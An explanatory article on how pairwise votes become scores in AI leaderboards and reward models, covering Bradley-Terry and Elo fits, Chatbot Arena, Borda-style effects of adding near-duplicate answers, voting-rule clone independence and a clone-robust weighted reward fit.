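# How the Choice of Options Compared Changes Which AI Answer or Model Wins

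## How do pairwise comparisons produce a winner?

Pairwise comparison ranks things by showing judges two at a time and asking which is better. AI developers use it because different people rarely score a chatbot's answers on the same scale, but almost anyone can pick the better of two. A statistical model then turns the picks into a score for each answer or AI model, and the highest score wins.

In one such comparison, a visitor to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people judge AI models, pasted in a multiple-choice biology question about the term for a plant's change between its haploid and diploid forms. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo gave only the correct option, "an alternation of generations". Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat chose the same option and explained it at length, including why the other options were wrong. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present the exchange in their paper *Chatbot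 Arena* as a case where a judge could reasonably prefer either answer. Someone checking homework might want only the term, while someone who doesn't understand the topic might want the explanation.

So a single vote is weak evidence, and the winner depends on the tally. In a sample of battles between these two models, Arena's users preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time. Two graduate students who fact-checked the answers preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time.

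A vote like this has two uses. A developer can store the two answers as a preference pair (one marked better, one worse) and train a reward model on many such pairs to score answers by itself. A leaderboard operator can instead count the vote as a match that one model won. The candidates are answers in the first case and whole models in the second, but the mathematics is nearly the same.

### From votes to scores

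Both uses rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each candidate one score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the difference between two options' scores affects their chances of winning, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of winning. An option that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance.

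Nobody observes the scores. An analyst has to find the ones that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Write W(i, j) for the number of times candidate i beat candidate j. The analyst picks the scores that maximise

log-likelihood = sum over all i and j of W(i, j) × log P(i beats j)

which is the form that Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Arena*, use for their voting site for image and video models. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

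With two candidates, the score difference is set to reproduce the observed win rate. GPT-4-Turbo's 81.2% win rate against Llama-2-13B corresponds to a lead of log(0.812/0.188), or 1.46. Chiang and colleagues' users also preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the older GPT-3.5-Turbo 76.3% of the time, a lead of 1.17. The difference between these leads puts GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.29 above Llama-2-13B, which predicts that it would win 57% of their matches, even if users had never compared the two directly.

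This means a new model can be ranked in a long list after being compared with only some of the others. But if GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B were compared directly and Llama won 60% of the votes, no three scores could reproduce all three percentages. The best fit would then be a compromise, and pairs with more votes would influence it more.

Leaderboards stretch the scale so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, which makes one unit of the score above about 174 points. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. A lead of 7 points gives

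1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)) ≈ 0.51

or 51 wins in 100. Even the model in fifteenth place, 34 points down, should win about 45 times in 100 against the leader. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of these rankings, gives margins of error of ±10 and ±5 for the top two, so their order is not settled. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank for this reason: the best and worst places that the margins allow.

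### Elo ratings and the order of matches

Chatbot Arena did not begin with a Bradley-Terry fit. At the launch in May 2023 Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, ranked models by Elo rating, the system that chess federations use. Elo's win probability is the same formula on the 400-point scale. The difference is in how the ratings come about. Instead of fitting all matches at once, the operator adjusts two ratings after every match:

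new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The number K sets the step size. Chess commonly uses a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model rated 1200 with an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1100. With K at 32, a win raises the favourite's rating by 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, and lowers the other model's by the same amount. If the favourite loses, its rating drops by 20.5 points, because a loss is further than a win from the expected result.

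The size of each rating change therefore depends on the current ratings, which depend on earlier matches. If A and B both start at 1400, K is 32, and each wins once, the more recent winner finishes ahead. Suppose A wins first, so that A rises to 1416 and B falls to 1384. A is now the favourite, so it drops 17.5 points when it loses the second match, and it finishes at 1398.5 against B's 1401.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are swapped.

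In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how match order affects ratings by simulating 1,000 matches between two models with a fixed chance of winning. They then reshuffled the same outcomes into as many as 10,000 orders, starting both models from 1400 each time. When the better model won at least 60% of matches, its rating stayed consistently higher. Near 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single order could put the worse model ahead. A large K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders mostly fixed the problem.

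Human votes showed the same pattern. Flan-t5-xxl beat the smaller Flan-t5-xl in 64% of judgments, and their Elo order stayed the same for every K and every number of reshuffles that Boubdir and colleagues tried. Dolly-v2-7b beat Dolly-v2-12b in only 51%, and their ratings were volatile when calculated from a single ordering of the matches. Leaderboards contain many pairs as closely matched as the Dolly models. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports that Chatbot Arena's developers replayed their matches in reverse order and saw ratings shift substantially.

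LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, first tried to tune K, then averaged ratings over 1,000 random orders of the votes. In December 2023 it switched to a Bradley-Terry fit. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update explains that Elo's game-by-game method suits chess because players improve and decline, and ratings can be adjusted without a central record of every game. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve or decline, and the site had the full history of votes. The Bradley-Terry fit uses only the win counts, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the scores. In the two-match example, it gives A and B equal scores.

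The switch barely changed the ranking, since averaging had already smoothed out most of the order effect. It did narrow the margins of error, which had been too wide under the averaged Elo method. The fit assumes that a model stays the same, but companies sometimes change a hosted model without notice. LMSYS therefore began to list dated versions of the same model separately.

### From scores to a trained model

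A reward model comes out of the same arithmetic. It is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a score r. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies the theory of voting to AI training, give the standard loss for one preference pair:

log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(preferred)))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's pick, so minimizing its sum over all pairs is again maximum likelihood estimation. A leaderboard fit estimates a separate score for each candidate, but the network computes scores from the text, so it can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

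The developer then uses these scores to train a language model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This alone could teach the model to write text that scores well but isn't sensible, so the developer subtracts a penalty for differing from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities over answers differ from the starting model's. The training objective is the average reward minus the KL divergence divided by β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. If training reaches the optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward.

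At this stage, small gaps in score can become large gaps in how often the model gives each answer. Consider only two answers, which the starting model gives equally often and whose scores differ by 0.5. That gap corresponds to 62% of annotators preferring the higher-scoring answer. The trained model gives that answer 62% of the time with β at 1, and 99% of the time with β at 10. Halpern and colleagues point out that training amplifies any distortion in the scores in the same way.

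### What someone has to choose

Every one of these calculations starts from a table of who beat whom, and somebody decided what would go into the table. The comparison set is everything that fixes which comparisons judges make. It has several parts:

- The candidates. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its published policy, admits only publicly available models to the leaderboard, asks for at least 1,000 votes each, and reserves the right to retire old ones. For a reward model, the candidates are whichever answers the developer happened to generate.
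- Their copies. Claude Opus 4.6 stands on Arena's list twice, at 1,503 with a "High" setting and at 1,496 without it. Candidates so similar that judges value them almost equally are near-duplicates, and a language model that answers one prompt many times produces plenty of them. Arena also lets companies test several variants before a release, a practice that critics dispute.
- The sampling settings. A higher sampling temperature makes a model's answers more varied, a lower one more predictable. Jiang and colleagues fix such settings for each image model in advance; on Arena, a company may choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that its model receives.
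- The opponents. Arena gives new and leading models extra matches, and puts at least one public model in every battle. Some automatic benchmarks go further and compare every model with a single anchor.
- The number of judgments per pair. In the November 2026 table, IT之家 lists 4,262 votes for the leader and 84,188 for Claude Opus 4.6 (High).
- The prompts. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge an earlier GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. An even mix of those two topics would give it 75%, and a mix with nine film prompts to every programming prompt under 58%.

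Arena corrects for one of these choices by reweighting the votes when it fits the scores. In its policy, it promises scores that stay unbiased however often the site samples each model. Chiang and colleagues define the target as the scores that would result if every pair of models met equally often. This corrects for uneven vote counts but does not determine which models are included in those pairs.

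If the Bradley-Terry formula described the judges' choices exactly, the list of candidates would hardly matter, because the gap between two scores would depend only on how those two candidates fare against each other. When the formula is only roughly right, the scores follow each candidate's average win rate over the comparison set, so the list can matter a good deal. Chiang and colleagues allow for an inexact formula when they compute margins of error, but those margins cover uncertainty about the best fit to a given set of pairs, not the effect of choosing a different set.

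Can these choices change the winner when no judge changes their mind? LMSYS faced a version of this question as soon as it separated the two dated releases of GPT-4. The March 2023 release scored 1201 and the June release 1152, a gap that predicts 57% wins for the older model. Users might have preferred the March release, but the gap could also have arisen because the site retired it that summer, so it never faced later models, or because the site's visitors changed in the meantime. LMSYS put the March release back online and matched it against the June release and other models. After 1,000 new votes its win rate was holding up, which makes the missing opponents an unlikely explanation for this gap.

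## Why can a losing option change which option wins?

If the Bradley-Terry formula described Arena's users exactly, missing opponents could have caused the gap between the two GPT-4 releases only by chance. Suppose that A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. With enough votes, an analyst could work out these scores from the win rates for any two of the three pairs, and the third pair's win rate would be consistent with them. Adding ten copies of C would bring in many more votes, but the analyst would still arrive at the same scores. Changing which options are compared makes the scores more or less precise, but it doesn't systematically raise or lower them.

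Predictions can still be very imprecise when the results behind them are nearly certain. Suppose X beats Z in 99% of matches, Y beats Z in 98%, and nobody compares X with Y. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of X beating Y are the odds of X beating Z divided by the odds of Y beating Z. Dividing 99 by 49 gives odds of about 2 to 1, so X should beat Y 67% of the time. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) vary the 99% by about one point. At 98.01%, X's predicted chance against Y falls to 50%. At 99.99%, it rises to 99.5% (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%). They prove that in any smooth model where the chance of winning depends only on a score difference, predictions can become arbitrarily sensitive to small changes in other preferences as those preferences approach 0 or 1.

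Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for this effect in a language model by training Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. In each dataset, one animal beat a second in 99% of their pairings, and the second beat the third at a rate that the researchers varied in steps of five percentage points. No pair compared the first with the third. The trained model's preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 over fairly small changes in the data. Some swings happened outside the region where the theory predicts them. The researchers suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training caused this.

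### When judges disagree

All of this assumes that one set of scores is true for everyone. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when that assumption fails. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data given to the scoring model, such as who the judge was or what the judge was looking for.

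In half of the preference pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half they picked the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given any label showing which criterion the annotators used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness pairs scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. The figure was 3.7% after training only on the harmlessness pairs and 25.1% after training on both.

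A smaller example makes it easier to see how a fit settles such disagreements. Suppose 100 judges rank three answers as follows:

- 55 judges rank them A, B, C.
- 25 judges rank them C, B, A.
- 15 judges rank them B, C, A.
- 5 judges rank them C, A, B.

In one-to-one comparisons, A beats B with 60% of the votes, A beats C with 55%, and B beats C with 70%. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, the candidate that wins a majority against every other candidate. C loses to both A and B.

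No three Bradley-Terry scores reproduce these percentages. The odds of A beating B are 1.5 and the odds of B beating C are 2.33. Under the model, the odds of A beating C must be the product of the two, 3.5, which is a win rate of 78%, but the judges preferred A to C only 55% of the time. Even with unlimited votes, the fitted scores would be a compromise between the three observed win rates.

### The average-win-rate theorem

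A theorem gives the order that this compromise produces. Suppose an analyst draws both candidates in each pair independently from the same distribution, in which candidate z has share D(z). Every candidate has its own score, free to take any value. Votes are unlimited, and the best-fitting scores are finite. Define

average win rate of y = sum over z of D(z) × P(y beats z)

and count a candidate drawn against itself as a tie. Then the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the candidates in exactly the order of their average win rates.

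The proof takes four steps. Write r(y) for the score of y, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

1. The fit minimises the average loss, which is minus the sum over all y and z of D(y) × D(z) × P(y beats z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)).
2. If r(y) rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate D(y) × sum over z of D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)].
3. At the minimum this rate is zero for every candidate. The average win rate of y therefore equals the sum over z of D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)), which is the average win rate that the scores predict for y.
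4. Write f(t) for the sum over z of D(z) × σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every candidate, and it always increases with t. Since the average win rate of y is f(r(y)), a higher average win rate always goes with a higher score, and the reverse.

The average win rate is also called the Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda. In the eighteenth century, he proposed a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. Dividing a candidate's points by the maximum possible gives its average win rate against the other candidates.

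The result is much older than reward models. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 3 in 1929. According to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026), he fitted his model to the 1924 New York chess tournament. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the model, and Lester Ford did again in 1957. Halpern and colleagues say these early authors assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had produced the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form in 2009.

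In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this result applies to reward models when the compared pairs are drawn uniformly. They also proved that it still holds with a penalty on large scores. Developers need such a penalty when one candidate wins every comparison, because its best-fitting score would otherwise be infinite.

In one simulation, each option had a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to every judge. Options above 0.8 were worth double their number to half the judges and nothing to the other half, so the average value kept rising past 0.8. But the average win rate fell at 0.8, from about 0.90 to 0.45, because half the judges ranked the options above 0.8 at the bottom. The learned scores closely followed the average win rate.

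A neural reward model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly because all its scores come from one set of weights, so raising one answer's score can raise or lower others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank an answer below one that every annotator considers worse. This can't happen when each answer's score can be set independently.

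### One copy of the last-placed answer

In the 100-judge example, let q be C's share of the comparison set. A's average win rate minus B's is

0.10 × (1 − q) − 0.15 × q = 0.10 − 0.25 × q

When the opponent is A or B, A's win rate is 0.10 higher than B's. For instance, A beats B 60% of the time, while B counts as winning 50% of the time against itself. When the opponent is C, B's win rate is 0.15 higher than A's, because B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C only 55% of the time. So A has the higher average win rate until C makes up more than 40% of the opponents, and then B does.

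With one copy of each answer, C's share is a third. Adding one exact copy of C raises it to a half.

| Comparison set | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Fitted score of A | Fitted score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55.0% | 53.3% | 0.545 | 0.477 | A |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 55.0% | 57.5% | 0.460 | 0.563 | B |

The table sets C's score to 0. On a leaderboard's scale, A's 12-point lead over B has become an 18-point lead for B. No judge has changed their mind, and 60% still prefer A to B.

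The change comes from the 15 judges who rank the answers B, C, A. Under Borda's count, a judge who prefers one answer to another gives it one point over the other, plus one more for each answer ranked between them. Before the copy of C is added, the 60 judges who prefer A give it 60 points over B. B gets 25 points over A from the judges who rank C, B, A and 30 from those who rank B, C, A, for a total of 55. The last group also ranks the copy between B and A, so their 30 points become 45, and B beats A by 70 to 60.

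Whether this is a flaw depends on where the candidates came from. A vote for one answer over another doesn't show how strongly the judge prefers it. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, reports Borda's reasoning that each candidate ranked below another should add equally to the estimate of the higher one's merit. If the candidates are a fair sample of the possible answers, a judge who places many of them between B and A probably sees a large difference. Halpern and colleagues add that Borda's rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, which some people want and others think leads to bland answers. But a second copy of C adds no information about how much better B is than A, because it only reflects how often somebody happened to generate C.

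The same arithmetic shows when a flip is impossible. The difference between two candidates' average win rates is a weighted average of their differences against each opponent, so if A does at least as well as B against every opponent, no choice of weights can put B ahead. This holds for the Bradley-Terry model and any other model in which the chance of winning rises with the score difference, including the older Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. A losing option can therefore change the winner only if the runner-up does better against it than the leader does.

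### When candidates meet different opponents

The theorem needs every candidate to face the same mix of opponents, and real comparison sets often don't provide that. The general condition for a Bradley-Terry fit, which follows from the likelihood in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), is that for every candidate i

sum over j of n(i, j) × σ(r(i) − r(j)) = number of matches that i won

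where n(i, j) is the number of times that i met j. Each candidate's predicted wins equal its actual wins against the opponents it met. But the left side is now a different function for each candidate, so the order of the scores can differ from the order of the raw win rates.

Analysts usually want a fit to account for the strength of opponents. Suppose one chess player wins 70% of games against a beginner, another wins 50% against a master, and the master beats the beginner 90% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit puts the second player far ahead despite the lower win rate. To compare teams with different schedules, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* proposes a round-robin winning percentage, the share of games a team would be expected to win if it played every other team equally often. When every pair of teams has played equally often, this equals the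 actual winning percentage.

The correction can still pick the wrong winner if its model is wrong. In the 100-judge example, if A and B are each compared only with C, B wins 70% of its matches and A wins 55%. The model therefore predicts that B would beat A 66% of the time, but A would actually win 60% of their matches.

Arena's reweighting for uneven vote counts makes the theorem apply again. Models then rank in order of their average win rate across the models on the list. If the list contains several versions of one model, each version counts as a separate opponent.

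### Two conditions with one name

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the name of two different conditions, one that the Bradley-Terry model assumes and one that Bradley-Terry rankings violate.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's version, from 1959, is a claim about how judges choose, so votes can show it to be false. It requires the ratio between the chance of picking A and the chance of picking B to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If a judge picks A twice as often as B when those are the only options, adding a C as attractive as B must make the chances 50%, 25% and 25%. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists, has this property. For pairs, Luce's condition implies the rule for multiplying odds that the 100 judges broke.

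The economist Kenneth Arrow's version requires the rule that combines the judges' rankings to order A and B based only on how each judge orders them. A Bradley-Terry fit violates this condition in the 100-judge example, because adding the copy of C reversed the order of A and B although no judge's view of them changed. This problem doesn't arise when Luce's condition holds for the whole population, because all comparisons then imply the same scores.

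Switching to another voting rule can't fully solve the problem. Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, any rule that turns every possible set of rankings into a group ranking, follows unanimous preferences and satisfies his condition must copy one judge. Suppose a third of judges rank A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the last third C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner. If a rule picks A, then removing B, a loser, leaves a contest that C wins by two to one. The same problem arises if the rule picks B or C. So under any rule that picks a single winner and follows the majority between two candidates, removing a loser will sometimes change the winner.

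### Clones, vote splitting and teaming

A weaker condition is achievable, and it covers the copies that are most clearly irrelevant. Tideman introduces it with a school election. At age 12, he was running for class treasurer against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

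Tideman defines two or more candidates as clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the group between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether any particular outside candidate wins or whether one of the clones wins, though it may change which clone wins.

Charlotte's nomination caused vote splitting, in which similar candidates hurt their own side. The opposite effect, in which similar candidates help their side, is called teaming. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, B′ and the other 40% rank them B, B′, A. Nobody puts A between B and B′, so B and B′ are clones. Without B′, A beats B with 60% of the votes. With B′ present, A's average win rate against the other two is still 60%, but B's is 70%, because B wins 40% of the time against A and 100% against B′. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for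 A, 1.55 for B and 0 for B′, which implies that B would beat A 58% of the time, even though 60% of the judges prefer A.

B wins because every judge ranks B′ below it. If judges were evenly divided between B and B′, B's average win rate would be only 45%, and A would stay ahead. With enough slightly worse copies, B can overcome almost any majority for A. If a share p of judges prefers A, B needs more than (2p − 1) / (1 − p) copies. One copy is enough when p is 60%, and nine are needed when p is 90%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors who understand how a reward model combines votes could influence it by choosing which comparisons to supply, as well as how to label them.

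Borda's rule is the usual example of teaming, but under it exact copies of an option can also hurt that option. In the example with 100 judges, B leads when the set contains A, B, C and a copy of C. Adding two exact copies of B reduces the share of options that are C or its copy from a half to a third, which puts A back in front. Each copy of B is one more opponent that A beats 60% of the time and that B can only tie with.

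Tideman checked 13 voting rules, and only two passed. These were the alternative vote (instant-runoff voting) and the GOCHA rule, which declares a tie whenever the leading candidates form a cycle. He then proposed a new rule, ranked pairs. The table compares some of the rules he discussed.

| Rule | How it picks a winner | Independent of clones? | Always elects a Condorcet winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
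| Plurality | Most first places | No | No |
| Borda | Most candidates ranked below it, over all ballots | No | No |
| Copeland | Most one-to-one majority wins | No | Yes |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | Only when clones come in pairs | Yes |
| Alternative vote | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with fewest first places and transfers those votes | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that contradict earlier ones | Yes, with a suitable tie-breaking rule | Yes |

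Some developers already use one of these rules, perhaps without meaning to. Before fitting a Bradley-Terry model, they replace the judges' split on each pair with the majority's choice, and Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the fit into Copeland's rule. Under that rule, A would win in both worked examples because it beats every other answer. In the three-way cycle, however, each candidate has one win, and adding a copy of C gives B a second.

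Ranked pairs also keeps A on top in both examples. With the 100 judges, it first accepts that B beats C (70%), then that A beats B (60%), then that A beats C (55%). A copy of C loses to A and B by the same majorities as C does. Tideman could prove independence of clones for his rule only when certain ties were absent. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, removed this condition by breaking ties in a particular way.

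The alternative vote needs each judge's full ranking, which a table of pairwise votes doesn't contain. Repeatedly dropping the candidate with the lowest average win rate, known as Baldwin's rule, doesn't give the same protection. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that, among rules that score the candidates and eliminate the lowest in rounds, only the single transferable vote (the alternative vote when there is one winner) satisfies an independence-of-clones property.

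All these guarantees depend on a strict definition of a clone. Two paraphrases are not clones if a single judge ranks another answer between them. Even maximal lotteries, which choose a winner at random with carefully balanced probabilities and ignore exact copies, can change when the copies are only approximate, as most near-duplicates from language models are.

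## Do near-duplicate answers change what a reward model learns?

A language model asked the same question a hundred times will rarely write the same long answer twice, but it may give the same few answers in many different wordings. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model often puts most of its probability on a few ideas and styles. Answers that share an idea differ mainly in phrasing, length or the order of their points. The number of versions of an idea in the comparison set depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers, including the sampling temperature, and has little to do with how much people like the idea.

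A developer can easily handle exact copies by merging them and pooling their votes. Near-duplicates are harder because the developer needs a cutoff for how similar two answers must be to merge, and changing one adjective could push a pair past that cutoff and turn one candidate into two. Answer A may also be similar enough to merge with B, and B with C, while A and C are too different to merge.

A scoring method that handled near-duplicates by itself would avoid this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) add in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with such a method, developers would not have to check each new answer against the whole dataset. It would also give some protection against people who add near-duplicates on purpose.

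### A definition for approximate clones

Procaccia and colleagues treat each answer as a point in space. The point can be the answer's embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A scoring method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of candidates and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new answer x′ within ε of an existing answer x always meets two conditions:

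1. The scores of x and x′ differ by at most δ.
2. The score of every existing candidate, including x, changes by at most δ.

The distance ε may depend on which candidates are already in the set. The definition also assumes representative data, meaning that each answer's share of the votes in a pair matches its share in the whole population. With fewer votes, comparisons involving x′ can provide information about x, so the scores should change.

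Tideman's independence of clones only prevents clones from changing which option wins. Procaccia and colleagues require a stronger condition because a developer uses all the scores, not just the highest, to train a language model.

### Why the ordinary fit fails

The usual method is a Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. It meets the first condition because its scores follow average win rates, which are almost the same for two answers that every annotator values almost equally. But a new answer changes the mix of opponents for every candidate, so the fit fails the second condition.

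Procaccia and colleagues prove the failure with three answers and three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | log 100 | log 10 | log 1 |
| 30% | log 10 | log 1 | log 100 |
| 30% | log 1 | log 100 | log 10 |

Each annotator chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with these scores, so everyone picks their favourite over their second choice 91% of the time and over their third choice 99% of the time. Across the population, a beats b with 64% of the votes, b beats c with 64%, and c beats a with 55%, so there is no Condorcet winner.

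The average win rates are 53.0% for a, 50.0% for b and 47.0% for c, so the fit ranks a first. Adding an exact copy of c changes the rates to 51.0% for a, 53.5% for b and 47.8% for each copy of c, so b ranks first. With a negligible penalty, a leads b by about 0.12 in score before the copy is added, and b leads a by about 0.10 afterward. The copy is at distance zero from c, so no ε, however small, could rule it out.

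In this population, b overtakes a once versions of c make up more than 42.5% of the comparison set, which takes less than a doubling of c. If a developer's sample held 100 versions each of a and b, 148 versions of c would be enough.

### Describing Paris

The proof gives every answer its own free score and assumes unlimited votes. To see whether the failure carries over to real text and a neural network, Procaccia and colleagues trained reward models on answers to one question, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers and also played the annotators, who came in three types:

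- 40% really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were very uninterested in food.
- 30% really liked food, were mildly interested in romance and were very uninterested in art.
- 30% really liked art, were mildly interested in food and were very uninterested in romance.

This is the pattern from the proof, with romance as a, art as b and food as c.

For each comparison in the first dataset, "Original", the researchers drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, allowing the same topic twice. The model wrote a brief description of Paris focused on each. The researchers then drew an annotator type, told the model to act as that annotator, and asked which description it preferred. They built the second dataset, "Clones", in the same way and with the same annotator types, but added restaurants as a fourth topic. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and each comparison used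 two new descriptions, so nearly every description was judged only once.

The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, to turn each description into a list of numbers. They reduced each list to 1,500 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then trained a small neural network, with two layers and a hidden size of 32, for 500 steps to turn these numbers into a score, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

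The network gave romance the highest average score after training on Original, but gave art the highest after training on Clones. The annotators' tastes were the same in both cases, and the new topic was a version of the one that the largest group of them liked least.

A description of restaurants is not a paraphrase of a description of food, though. The balance of topics changed, with food and restaurants together making up half of the texts in Clones, compared with a third for food in Original. If the simulated annotators behaved like those in the proof, this increase would take the share past the 42.5% at which the winner changes. Because the datasets were the same size, the expected number of direct comparisons between romance and art also fell, from about 222 to 125. Drawing "food" twice as often would probably have had much the same effect.

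The experiment shows that a neural network can inherit the problem even when nearly every text has only one vote. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the tastes and topics to produce it. They acknowledge that answers to a plain "describe Paris" prompt might not fall into such distinct categories.

### Weighting answers by the space around them

Their remedy is to count an answer for less when it has close neighbours. The weighted fit works as follows:

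1. Choose a reference space S that stands for all possible answers, and place each candidate in it as a point.
2. Assign every point of S to the nearest candidate, splitting ties equally. This divides S into regions, one around each candidate, in what geometers call a Voronoi diagram.
3. Give each candidate x a weight w(x), the share of S that lies in its region. The weights add up to 1.
4. Multiply each pair's term in the fit by the weights of both candidates, and each candidate's penalty by its own weight.

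The fitted scores r are those that minimise

−(sum over all x and y of w(x) × w(y) × P(x beats y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y))) + (λ/2) × (sum over all x of w(x) × r(x)²)

where σ is the logistic function. The resulting order follows a weighted average win rate, in which each opponent y counts in proportion to w(y) instead of equally. If the candidates are evenly spread over S, all weights are equal and the order is the same as in the ordinary fit. Another way to read the formula is as an estimate of what the fit would be if the dataset contained every answer in S, with each missing answer replaced by its nearest neighbour in the data.

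Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three points at corners of a unit square. They then add a fourth point at (0.9, 1), close to the corner at (1, 1).

| Candidate | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | none | 0.395 |

The two neighbours' combined share is 0.420, up from 0.375 for (1, 1) alone. If every candidate counted equally, the share would have risen from a third to a half.

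Combining this example with the one from the proof shows how much the weights help. Suppose a is at (0, 0), b is at (1, 0) and c is at (1, 1), and the new point at (0.9, 1) has the same win rates as c. Before the new point is added, a's weighted average win rate is 1.6 percentage points above b's. Adding it cuts a's lead to 0.15 points, whereas with equal weights b would lead by 2.5 points. As the new point moves closer to c, the pair's total weight returns to 0.375 and a's lead recovers to 1.6 points, so the weights protect strongly against very close copies and less as the distance grows.

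Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's scores are Lipschitz continuous. This means that the difference between an annotator's scores for two answers is never more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Their argument breaks the addition of x′ into three changes:

- The candidate x takes over the small amount of weight that x and x′ together gain from their neighbours. This moves the scores only slightly.
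- x splits into two identical candidates that share its weight, which changes no scores at all.
- One of the two takes on the real win rates of x′. These are close to those of x because the annotators' scores vary smoothly.

In the Paris experiment, weighting had the intended effect. The average scores for romance, art and food were roughly the same whether the network learned from Original or from Clones.

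### What the guarantee depends on

The weights depend on the reference space as well as on the answers. Suppose the developer in the square example had chosen a rectangle twice as tall, running from 0 to 2 on the vertical axis. With only the original three candidates, c's region would then cover 69% of the space, and b would beat a by 8.6 points. The winner would change even though the votes are the same and there are no duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only once someone has fixed the embedding, the distance measure and the reference space. The developer therefore has to decide when two answers count as close, instead of having to find duplicates.

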